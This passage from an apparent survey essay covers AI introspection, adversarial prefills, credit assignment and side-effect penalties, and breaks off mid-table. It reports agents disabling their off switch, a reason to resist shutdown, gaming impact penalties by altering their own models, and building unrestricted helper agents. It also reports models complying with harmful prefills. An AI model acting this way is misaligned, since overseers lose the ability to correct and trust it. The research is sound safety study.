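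Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a possible reason for this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three models to say where. One small group of attention heads influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which place it named. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal activity, the models mostly stopped reporting changes, even when the later heads still carried information about the place.

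*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but questions whether they do so by representing their own internal states. They might simply respond to something irregular and then describe it. Similarly, a model that disowns a strange word may have found that the word doesn't match its intention, or only that the word is strange.

### Disowning harm and disowning authorship

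Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked ten open-weight models Lindsey's question word for word. They began each reply to a harmful request with text that agreed to help (a prefill), let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed the reply as intended 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B did best, claiming about 87% of its natural replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. Only models with at least 8 billion parameters claimed natural replies clearly more often than prefilled ones.

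Much of this apparent recognition seems to come from the models' training to refuse harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusal from six models, and the difference nearly vanished in all of them. Removing random patterns also reduced the difference in some models, so the refusal pattern may not be the only cause. When the prefills were harmless, the Qwen models claimed prefilled and natural replies about equally often, which suggests that they had been disowning harmful content rather than text written by someone else. The Gemma models still distinguished prefilled replies from natural ones.

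The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not there had been a prefill. Training models to better answer the question about intention did not improve their answers about tampering, and it made most of the models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill.

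In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided harmful content by asking models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings, then inserted text that argued for one side. They measured whether the model said the text wasn't its own and, separately, whether it returned to its usual preference.

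When the inserted text was reasoning that argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it about 35% of the time, and it never disowned its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, was 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of such insertions. It returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, but often without identifying the insertion. Across all the models, detecting an insertion and returning to the usual preference were almost unrelated. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were about as likely as before to follow it.

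Models also rarely mention an insertion unless someone asks. Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the replacement unprompted, although several models could identify replaced replies at rates well above chance when asked directly.

Coding agents are a harder case because their transcripts contain many tool calls and results. Wang and colleagues showed models records of attempts to fix real software problems and asked whether they had produced the assistant's messages. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) examines a related tendency to rate actions more highly when they appear to be the model's own. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus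 4.5 did best, but it sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its accuracy. The program that runs a model can record which tokens the model generated and which came from elsewhere, so it doesn't need such clues.

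## Separating the effect of an action from luck

An agent that knows it took an action still has to work out how much the action contributed to what followed. Reinforcement learners face this problem throughout training, because they make actions more or less likely based on the rewards that follow, and some of those rewards are due to luck.

The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards discounted:

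G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is between 0 and 1. As before, V(s), the value function, is the average return from state s under the agent's usual policy, Q(s,a) is the average if the agent takes action a first, and the advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s). The small examples below ignore discounting.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) describes two people who each pick their favourite numbers in a lottery. One of them wins a million dollars. By the but-for test, the winner's choice of numbers caused the win, since other numbers would have lost. But every choice had the same expected return before the draw, so the winner's choice had an advantage of zero. Most people would call the winner lucky.

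If a learner strengthened actions in proportion to their returns, winning a million in a lottery would make it much more likely to pick the same numbers again. Subtracting a ticket's average return would barely help, because a million minus a small average is still nearly a million. All numbers win equally often, so these mistakes cancel out over enough draws. Crediting an action with everything that follows it is right on average, but a learner may need an enormous amount of experience before its estimates are accurate.

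### The advantage as a causal effect

Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, define the effect of action a on some quantity X, in state s, as

E[X | s, a] − E[X | s].

Like Corcoll and colleagues' measure of controlled effects, this measure compares the action with the agent's average behaviour. It takes the average value of an outcome X after the action and subtracts the average value of X under the agent's usual behaviour. If X is the return, the difference is the advantage. Because the definition uses ordinary conditional averages instead of the do-operator, the difference is a causal effect only if the agent sees the whole state and nothing hidden influences both its action and the result.

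The advantage excludes rewards that an action doesn't affect. Suppose an agent makes ten choices in a row between "up", which gives a reward of 1, and "down", which gives 0, and no choice affects the later ones. If the agent goes up half the time, Q for going up at the first step is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, most of which comes from later choices. If the agent then learns to go up 90% of the time at the later steps, this Q rises to 9.1, although the first choice has the same effect as before. The advantage stays at 0.5. Pan and colleagues suggest that this stability makes the advantage easier to learn than Q in many problems.

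### Dividing a return into skill and luck

The advantage depends only on the state and the action, so it is the same whether the lottery ticket wins or loses. To account for the rest of the return, Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as the choices of an imaginary second agent, nature. After the agent acts, nature picks the next state s′ according to the environment's probabilities. Nature's choice has an advantage too:

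B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a].

It is positive when the agent lands in a better state than it should have expected after its action. The whole return then breaks down exactly:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ,aₜ) + γB(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)].

The first term is the average return from the starting state, the A terms are skill, and the B terms are luck.

For example, suppose an agent can take a guaranteed 4 points or a gamble that gives 10 points with probability 0.3. The gamble gives 3 points on average. If the agent chooses each option half the time, its average return is 3.5 points.

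| What happened | Return | Average return | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the certain points | 4 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Gambled and won | 10 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +7 |
| Gambled and lost | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −3 |

The winning gamble earned the most points but was still a mistake. To separate the effect of its actions from luck, an agent has to estimate the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as those of its own actions. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) reduces the computation this requires and extends the method to agents that see only part of the state. On 47 Atari games, it performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an established learning algorithm, with 10% of the data.

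When part of the state is hidden, "luck" also includes facts that were settled before the agent acted. If an agent opens a door and finds treasure that was already in the room behind it, the discovery raises the agent's expected return and so counts as luck.

### Judging an action in hindsight

Another approach starts from the outcome and works backwards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare how likely an action was given what happened later with how likely the policy was to choose it in the first place:

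P(a | s, later outcome) / P(a | s).

Suppose an agent presses a button in half of its runs. If it pressed the button in 80% of the runs in which a door later opened, the ratio is 80% to 50%, or 1.6, and pressing gets credit for the door opening. Pressing would get no credit if the ratio were 1, meaning the agent pressed the button just as often in those runs as it did overall. Many standard methods instead give more credit to actions that came shortly before a reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that time is a reasonable guide to cause and effect, but think a learned measure can improve on it.

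Hindsight can also provide a fairer standard for judging the return. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has just met. Her team wins because her partner, Megan, turns out to be excellent. If Alice expected an even chance of winning, the result looks much better than average, and a simple learner would reinforce her mistakes. Once she knows how good Megan is, a win is about what she should have expected, so her play gets almost no credit.

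The method subtracts V(s,Φ) from the return instead of V(s), where Φ is information that arrives after the action. Φ must contain no information about which action the agent took. Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the learner's updates are still correct on average, and that the advantage estimates vary no more than with V(s) and often less.

A game in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows why the condition matters. A coin toss gives a reward of 100 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent's action adds 1 or 0. If the agent picks each action half the time, the average reward is 50.5. The last three columns show the action's credit when the learner subtracts different averages.

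| Coin | Action adds | Payout | Credit using the overall average | Credit using the average for that coin result | Credit using the average for that payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 101 | +50.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Heads | 0 | 100 | +49.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | −49.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | −50.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the learner compares each return with the overall average, the coin's effect is so large that it hides the action's. The learner can use the coin result in hindsight because the action has no influence on it, and doing so gives the right credit every time. The payout predicts the return even better, but it reveals the action, since only the better action produces 101 or 1. A learner that uses the payout concludes that it got exactly what it should have expected, whatever it did, and never learns to prefer the better action. Mesnard and colleagues call this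 a form of learned helplessness.

One network learns to extract Φ from the whole run. A second network predicts the action from Φ, and training penalises the first network for any information in Φ that helps this prediction. In a test where the agent had to match a number and received a noisy reward, noise badly hurt an ordinary learner but generally did not affect the new method. The new method did worse with almost no noise than with more noise, because Φ still revealed a little about the action and the agent attributed some of its own results to chance. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse.

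The method also helped when the reward came long after the action that earned it. In one task, an agent could pick up a key, collect apples in a second room and then use the key to open a door for 1 point. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10 points, depending on the run, and this variation hid the small reward for the door. An ordinary learner needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door. An agent using the new method learned to open it quickly and consistently.

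### Replaying a run with different actions

With a simulator, a learner can replay the run and change some of its actions. Li and colleagues use such replays to divide the credit for a return among all the actions that led to it. Their formula comes from the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to share gains among people who cooperate. The credit for action t is

φₜ = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)], where f(Z) = Y − Y_Z.

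T is the number of actions, and the sum runs over every set Z of actions that excludes t. Y is the actual return, and Y_Z is the return when the learner replaces the actions in Z with fresh choices from a baseline policy. The formula is equivalent to replacing the actions one at a time, measuring how much the return falls when action t is replaced, and averaging that drop over every possible order.

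Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then unlock a door to earn 1 point, and its baseline policy does each correctly half the time. In a successful run, replacing only the key action lowers the expected return from 1 to 0.5. If the door action has already been replaced, replacing the key action lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25. The key action's credit is the average of these two drops, 0.375, and the door action gets the same. Under the advantage, the key action would get 0.25 and the door action 0.5, because picking up the key raises the expected return from 0.25 to 0.5 and unlocking the door raises it from 0.5 to 1. The equal split seems fairer because the two actions were equally necessary.

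The credit an action gets also depends on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues calculated the credit for each of the 13 steps in a larger key-and-door puzzle. The steps got roughly equal credit when the baseline was random behaviour, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline was a policy that already headed for the goal.

One experiment tested whether better credit assignment leads to better learning, using a 100-step task in which at most two actions matter. The first action chooses between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its last action is correct and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start gives a reward of about 1 or nothing, regardless of what the agent does next. The skill branch is better, but an agent that still picks its last action at random averages about 0.5 on either branch.

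Without added noise, several existing methods matched or beat the new one, which estimated each action's credit only roughly because it used just one replay per run. Hindsight credit assignment failed even without noise, because both branches end with the same observation, which therefore doesn't reveal which branch the agent chose.

The researchers then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over the whole run, this noise has a standard deviation of about 29, while the best results on the two branches differ by about 0.5. The new method now did better than all the others, and two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. A replay reuses the recorded reward, including its noise, whenever it reaches the same state and takes the same action. Most of the noise therefore cancels when the learner subtracts one return from the other.

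In another 100-step task, only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in every run, while REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. These are small artificial tasks. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and rerun events with one action changed, which few agents outside a laboratory can do.

### Correct on average, wrong on the occasion

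Even these replays don't always recover what an action did on a particular occasion. In both of the buildings described earlier, an alarm sounds half the time whether or not the agent presses a button. The press never matters in the first building, but a hidden relay makes it decisive every time in the second. Suppose the agent earns 1 point when the alarm sounds, presses the button half the time, and has just pressed it and heard the alarm. With everything else held fixed, the press deserves no credit in the first building and 0.5 in the second.

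In both buildings, the advantage is zero and the Shapley method gives 0.25. When a replay changes an action, it redraws the random events that follow, so it treats the alarm after "no press" as a new coin toss. Li and colleagues note that this assumption doesn't affect which policy is best but changes the credit for a single run.

Mesnard and colleagues' method could give 0.5 in the second building if Φ recorded the relay's position. But the sound of the alarm also satisfies the condition on Φ, because it reveals nothing about whether the agent pressed the button. Since the alarm predicts the reward perfectly, training would favour it, and the press would get no credit. Their proof that the method recovers counterfactuals rules out such cases by assuming that a real causal influence always produces a statistical dependence.

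None of these errors matters for learning what to do, because pressing the button doesn't make the alarm more likely in either building, and all three methods give the press zero credit on average. But an agent that has to say what set off this particular alarm needs more than the average credit.

### Agents that explain their failures in words

Developers also use hindsight credit to train language-model agents. According to *TreeHCA* (2026), GiGPO compares actions that an agent took from the same situation in different attempts. Another method, HCAPO, shows the model a successful outcome and has it score the actions that came before it.

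Some agents instead write down what they think went wrong. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, a language model that fails a task writes a short account of the failure and reads it before trying again, with no change to its weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this raised the share of programming problems solved on the HumanEval test from 80%, for GPT-4 without reflection, to 91%. The survey also warns that a wrong lesson can reinforce itself. An agent that wrongly concludes that a method never works may stop trying it and never discover the mistake.

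Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, found extreme cases in old Reflexion logs from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the 134 tasks. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first nearly repeated an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections from these 16 tasks named the object the task involved. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct instructions appeared at the start of every attempt.

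To find out whether these memories did harm, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. On its first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had taken it seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, so bad reflections can't be the only reason it struggled with them. The comparison with the original runs is also uncertain, because the paper reports both that the agent took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks and that it solved none of them within ten.

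An agent can know which object it was supposed to move and still misjudge which action went wrong, so naming the right object is only a rough sign of a correct diagnosis. When Dixit and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only two of the 16 tasks.

*BenchTrace* (2026) separately tests whether an agent can tell that a failure occurred, find the steps where it happened and explain it. In 6% of cases, the two models tested were wrong about whether a failure had occurred. They had much more trouble finding and explaining failures, and wrong explanations were the most common kind of error.

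Dixit and colleagues blame stuck reflections on feedback that reveals only whether the agent succeeded. Reflections got stuck in 82% of the online shopping tasks they examined, which gave only this kind of feedback, but in 17% of the programming problems, where tests showed what had failed. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this doesn't establish that the feedback caused the gap.

In another test, a program did part of the diagnosis. Before the agent wrote its reflection, the program searched the log and listed any actions that had been repeated or had done nothing. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. But the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name the exact objects, which could explain much of the rise. The clearest sign of a benefit came from a task that the agent had failed both without memory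 and when asked to quote the failed step itself. With the list, it realised that its attempts to use a lamp were doing nothing, looked for another lamp and finished the task.

### Credit that the agent doesn't keep

A reinforcement learner can be trained with accurate credit for its actions and still be unable to state what it caused. In Mesnard and colleagues' method, the policy chooses actions from what the agent has observed so far. The networks that process the run in hindsight only calculate how much to strengthen each action. The learning algorithm uses that number to adjust the policy's weights, but the policy never receives it as input. The trained agent reliably picks up the key, but it may have no record that picking up the key earned the point in a particular run.

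Good credit assignment could likewise make the coding agent less likely to lower a time limit when queries are slow, without enabling it to say whether its edit caused a test to fail. A Reflexion agent has a statement about its failure that it can read and act on, but the method doesn't ensure that the statement is true.

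## Side effects and the choice of baseline

Most of what an agent changes has no effect on its reward. A robot that earns a reward for carrying a box across a room still earns the full reward if it breaks a vase on the way. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent caused that its task didn't require. Good credit assignment won't discourage it, because credit depends only on reward. Designers could penalize broken vases, but they can't list everything an agent should leave alone.

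Impact penalties are an attempt to do without the list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

task reward − β · d(s, s′),

where s is the state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. Intended changes cost points too. An agent that makes an omelette pays for the eggs it breaks, but the reward for the omelette should outweigh that cost, whereas saving a few seconds shouldn't outweigh the cost of a vase.

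The formula penalizes any difference between s and s′, whatever caused it. It measures the agent's own effects only if s′ is the state the world would have been in without the agent. Choosing a baseline therefore means estimating that state, and a wrong estimate can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test games, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An example with invented numbers shows what each baseline encourages. Suppose the vase, if left on the belt, breaks at step 3 of a 10-step run, and the reward is 10 points, given only once. Let β be 1, and let the penalty be 1 point for each step at which the vase is broken in either the current state or the baseline state, but not both. The agent can leave the vase alone, take it off at step 1, or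 take it off at step 1 and put it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 5.

| Baseline | Leave the vase alone | Take it off | Take it off, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −8 | 10 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Stepwise inaction, comparing the present only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, comparing the future too | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The vase was intact then, so the agent loses a point for every step the vase is broken and does best by rescuing it. But if the owner put the vase on the belt to get rid of it, and the agent has some other job, the agent earns nothing for touching the vase. Without the 10 points, the first row becomes −8, 0 and −6, so the agent still does best by rescuing the vase, now against the owner's wishes. This is called interference, where the agent prevents a change it did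 not cause because the penalty counts that change against it. The same thing happens in another game, where the agent takes away sushi that the belt is carrying to a hungry diner.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also removes the task reward to define an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, with no task to do, some course of action would score higher than the default, such as doing nothing.

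The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase would have broken at step 3, so leaving it alone carries no penalty and the incentive to interfere disappears. But a rescued vase differs from the baseline, and is penalized, at every step from 3 to 10. The agent therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting its 10 points and putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

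Stepwise inaction, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, compares the world with what it would be if the agent had done nothing at only the latest step. An earlier rescue is then part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. However, when a vase that the agent put back reaches the drop, it breaks whether or not the agent acts at that moment. The break is therefore also part of the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty for it.

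Inaction rollouts correct this by simulating doing nothing from both states and comparing the two futures. Taking the vase off the belt brings an immediate penalty of 8 points, one for each step at which the vase would otherwise have been broken, and putting it back adds another 6. The agent now does best by taking the vase off and not putting it back.

This last result depends on β. If β were above 1.25, the penalty for the rescue would exceed the 10 points it earns, and the agent would let the vase break. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the usual procedure, in which designers start with a high β and lower it until the agent does its job. They warn that one reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

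### Measuring how far the world has moved

To write the penalty in this example, someone had to decide that vases matter. A more general approach is to measure which states the agent could still reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. With γ = 1, R(x; y) is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y from x.

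The simplest penalty of this kind is 1 − R(s; s′), which penalizes the agent for being unable to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so once the agent has broken one of a hundred vases, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Relative reachability averages the loss over every state x in the set S of possible states:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

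If a room has n vases and nothing else that can change, it has 2ⁿ possible states, because each vase is either intact or broken. All of these states are reachable while every vase is intact. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, so with γ set to 1, the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase adds 0.25, and breaking a tenth adds less than 0.001, so the penalty is almost the same for ten broken vases as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most.

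Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of N reward functions that have nothing to do with the agent's task:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent could earn under reward function i from state s. With the stepwise baseline, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the penalty for an action a as

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

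where ∅ is doing nothing. This looks much like the advantage, but it subtracts the value of doing nothing instead of the agent's average, and it covers goals the agent isn't pursuing.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, whereas attainable utility also penalizes gains. In a game where agents could disable their own off switch, those using the inaction baseline did so when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains.

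### What the grid worlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in small grid games, and the results mostly matched the reasoning above. Both relative reachability and attainable utility made agents take the diner's sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but not with either inaction baseline. Most penalties made agents put the vase back on the belt with plain inaction, but none did with stepwise inaction. One exception was relative reachability with γ = 1, which didn't cause offsetting even with plain inaction. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so that measure didn't penalize it and the agent had no reason to put the vase back.

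In a third game, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest route involves pushing it into a corner where it gets stuck for good. The simple unreachability penalty failed with every baseline because both routes make the starting state unreachable. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led agents to take the longer route.

On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi game and 0.98 in the vase game. Those two games therefore show which penalties make a mostly harmless agent worse, and only the box game shows a penalty preventing damage. The researchers also chose the best β for each penalty in each game using a measure of safe performance that the agent couldn't see, and a designer who had such a measure for the real world would have little need for the penalty.

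In their 2020 paper, side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The future-task method therefore gives the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do. A later task whose goal would take N steps to reach is worth γᴺ, and the bonus averages this over many possible goals.

By itself, this bonus encourages interference, since an agent that takes the sushi can do more with it than one that lets the diner eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary copy that followed the default policy from the start. If the agent needs N steps to reach a goal and the copy needs N′, the goal is worth γ raised to the larger of the two. With γ = 0.9, a goal that is 2 steps away for the agent and 5 for the copy is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 instead of 0.9² = 0.81. Once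 the diner has eaten the sushi in the copy's world, goals involving the sushi are worth nothing, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the world is deterministic. In that case, the method also encourages the same behaviour as relative reachability.

The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run. In the last two games, the agent collects coins and may get boxes stuck on the way. The future-task figures are for agents that estimated the bonus with a neural network.

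| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | 2 boxes and coins | 3 boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

An exact version of the method with a baseline avoided all side effects and interference in the first four games, but it ran out of memory in the fifth.

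These experiments showed that the baseline can determine whether a penalty helps or harms, but they did not lead to an accepted solution. Turner and colleagues extended attainable utility to more complex environments in 2020, but a year later Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and that solving it would require a new baseline. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found hardly any work on how an agent with an imperfect model of the world should estimate its impact.

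### When undoing an effect is right

Stepwise inaction removes every incentive to offset, but people sometimes want an agent to offset its effects. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. It then gains nothing by closing the door, because the broken vase has become the default outcome. If the penalty counts every difference, closing the door even adds to the penalty, since it saves a vase that doing nothing would have broken. The plain inaction baseline gives the right incentive, because the vase would have survived if the agent had never left.

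The 2020 paper therefore returns to the plain inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the belt example, a designer could replace the single reward of 10 points with 2 points for every step the vase is off the belt. Rescuing the vase at step 1 and leaving it off the belt would then earn 20 − 8 = 12 points, and putting it back at step 2 would earn 2 − 2 = 0.

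Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead. The agent should leave alone whatever follows from achieving its goal, such as the survival of the rescued vase, and may undo everything else, such as the open door. This would require knowing which of the agent's effects came from achieving the goal and which from the steps taken to achieve it. So far, they can define this difference only for tasks with a clear goal state.

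### Chance and chaos

So far, the belt has behaved the same way in every run. Krakovna and colleagues also consider a room where a visitor walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the visitor, and it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time.

If a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over and breaking a vase, averaging over the possible outcomes gives a baseline in which the vase is 10% broken. When the visitor does knock it over, the world differs from this baseline by 0.9, although the agent did nothing. Catching the vase would reduce the difference to 0.1, so an agent penalized for this difference has a reason to interfere.

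Krakovna and colleagues would instead compare the agent's run with a strict counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on that same occasion. In a simulator, this means using the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events, so the visitor appears in both runs or in neither. If the visitor appears, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it break and a penalty of 1 for catching it. If nobody comes, an agent that breaks the vase gets a penalty of 1. The researchers write that it is unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

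Sharing a seed doesn't help if tiny differences grow. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could change the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so alter who is born. An exact comparison would penalize the agent for all of this. Every action would appear to have enormous effects, so the agent would do nothing. According to Lindner and colleagues, the problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

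Lindner and colleagues recount a proposal that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made in 2017, which is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. The penalty would depend on the difference between

p(s | the agent's actions) and p(s | the baseline's actions).

If the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30% whether or not the agent moves a box, moving the box counts as having no impact on the rain, even if it happens to determine whether it rains that day. Similarly, if a visitor has a 10% chance of breaking the vase whether the agent works or does nothing, the agent gets no penalty for working. Lindner and colleagues knew of no existing penalty that compares probabilities in this way.

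However, a measure based on probabilities can miss what an action did, because probabilities describe only what it tends to do. In the building with the hidden relay, every press of the button decides whether the alarm sounds, but by this measure pressing it has no impact. That may be acceptable when an agent is choosing what to do and can't know the relay's position, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know afterwards whether the agent set off the alarm.

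### When doing nothing does harm

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent that is in the middle of something. A driver who does nothing on a winding road will soon crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that with stepwise inaction, an agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also spill in the crash caused by doing nothing. Plain inaction fails too if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver. Rollouts have a related flaw, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that jumps. The rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after the jump, so the simulated agent can't prepare to land.

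The 2020 paper replies that a baseline doesn't have to be safe. It represents what happens by default, and if the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it. This makes sense for a vase that somebody else put on a belt, but it also implies that a driver who lets go of the wheel didn't cause the resulting crash, and the same comparison failed for the agent standing beside a bomb.

A better baseline for the car would be to keep following the road. But then someone has to define normal conduct for each kind of work, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to do in a way that doesn't depend on the task. For rollouts, Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction, which would let the jumping agent land.

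Even with the right baseline, a penalty may measure the wrong things. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Naiff and Goel describe a more extreme case, in which an agent slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. An agent could know exactly which changes it caused and still need someone to tell it which ones matter.

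Some penalties also miss what an agent does through others. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that penalties for gaining abilities cover only what the agent itself can do, so the agent could build a second agent without the same limits or persuade a person to act for it.

### Who works out what would have happened

An agent trained with an impact penalty may behave as though it knew which changes it had caused. In the 2018 experiments, the simulator, a perfect model of the game, computed what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The training program compared this with what had happened and gave the agent a single number. The agent could therefore learn to leave the sushi alone without representing what would otherwise have happened to the sushi.

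The 2020 experiments used a partly learned baseline. The agent sometimes did nothing during training, and the program used the recorded outcomes to estimate what would happen by default. Where the agent had never tried doing nothing, the program assumed that the world would stay as it was. The results were similar to those with a perfect model.

That assumption could do more harm elsewhere. If an agent had never stood still near a moving belt, the program would predict that the belt doesn't move and count the belt's movement as the agent's effect. The agent therefore has to do nothing often enough, and in enough different situations, for the program to learn what happens by default. If it stands still only when the room is quiet, the program will learn that nothing happens without it. Random probing would avoid this bias. The agent also needs a way of doing nothing, which a moving car lacks.

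A learned substitute for the simulator would also have to predict what people and machines would do over a long period without the agent, starting from a state the agent only partly sees. To judge a single occasion, it would have to infer hidden facts, such as whether a visitor was on the way. Naiff and Goel add that its estimates of impact should still match what people mean by impact after the agent has learned more about the world.

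Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent that estimates its own impact has a conflict of interest, because it can reduce its penalty either by doing less damage or by changing its model to predict less damage. They think the incentive to change the model is stronger than the incentive for ordinary reward tampering, because a model that underestimates impact would also free the agent to pursue its other goals.

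### Comparing the world before and after

Developers now measure the side effects of language-model agents mainly by inspecting what the agents leave behind. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on about 7,400 small tasks, such as completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. For several measures, a program compares the final files with the originals and counts any unrequested difference. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among ten combinations of a 2025 model and the program around it.

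| Unrequested change | Kind of job | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
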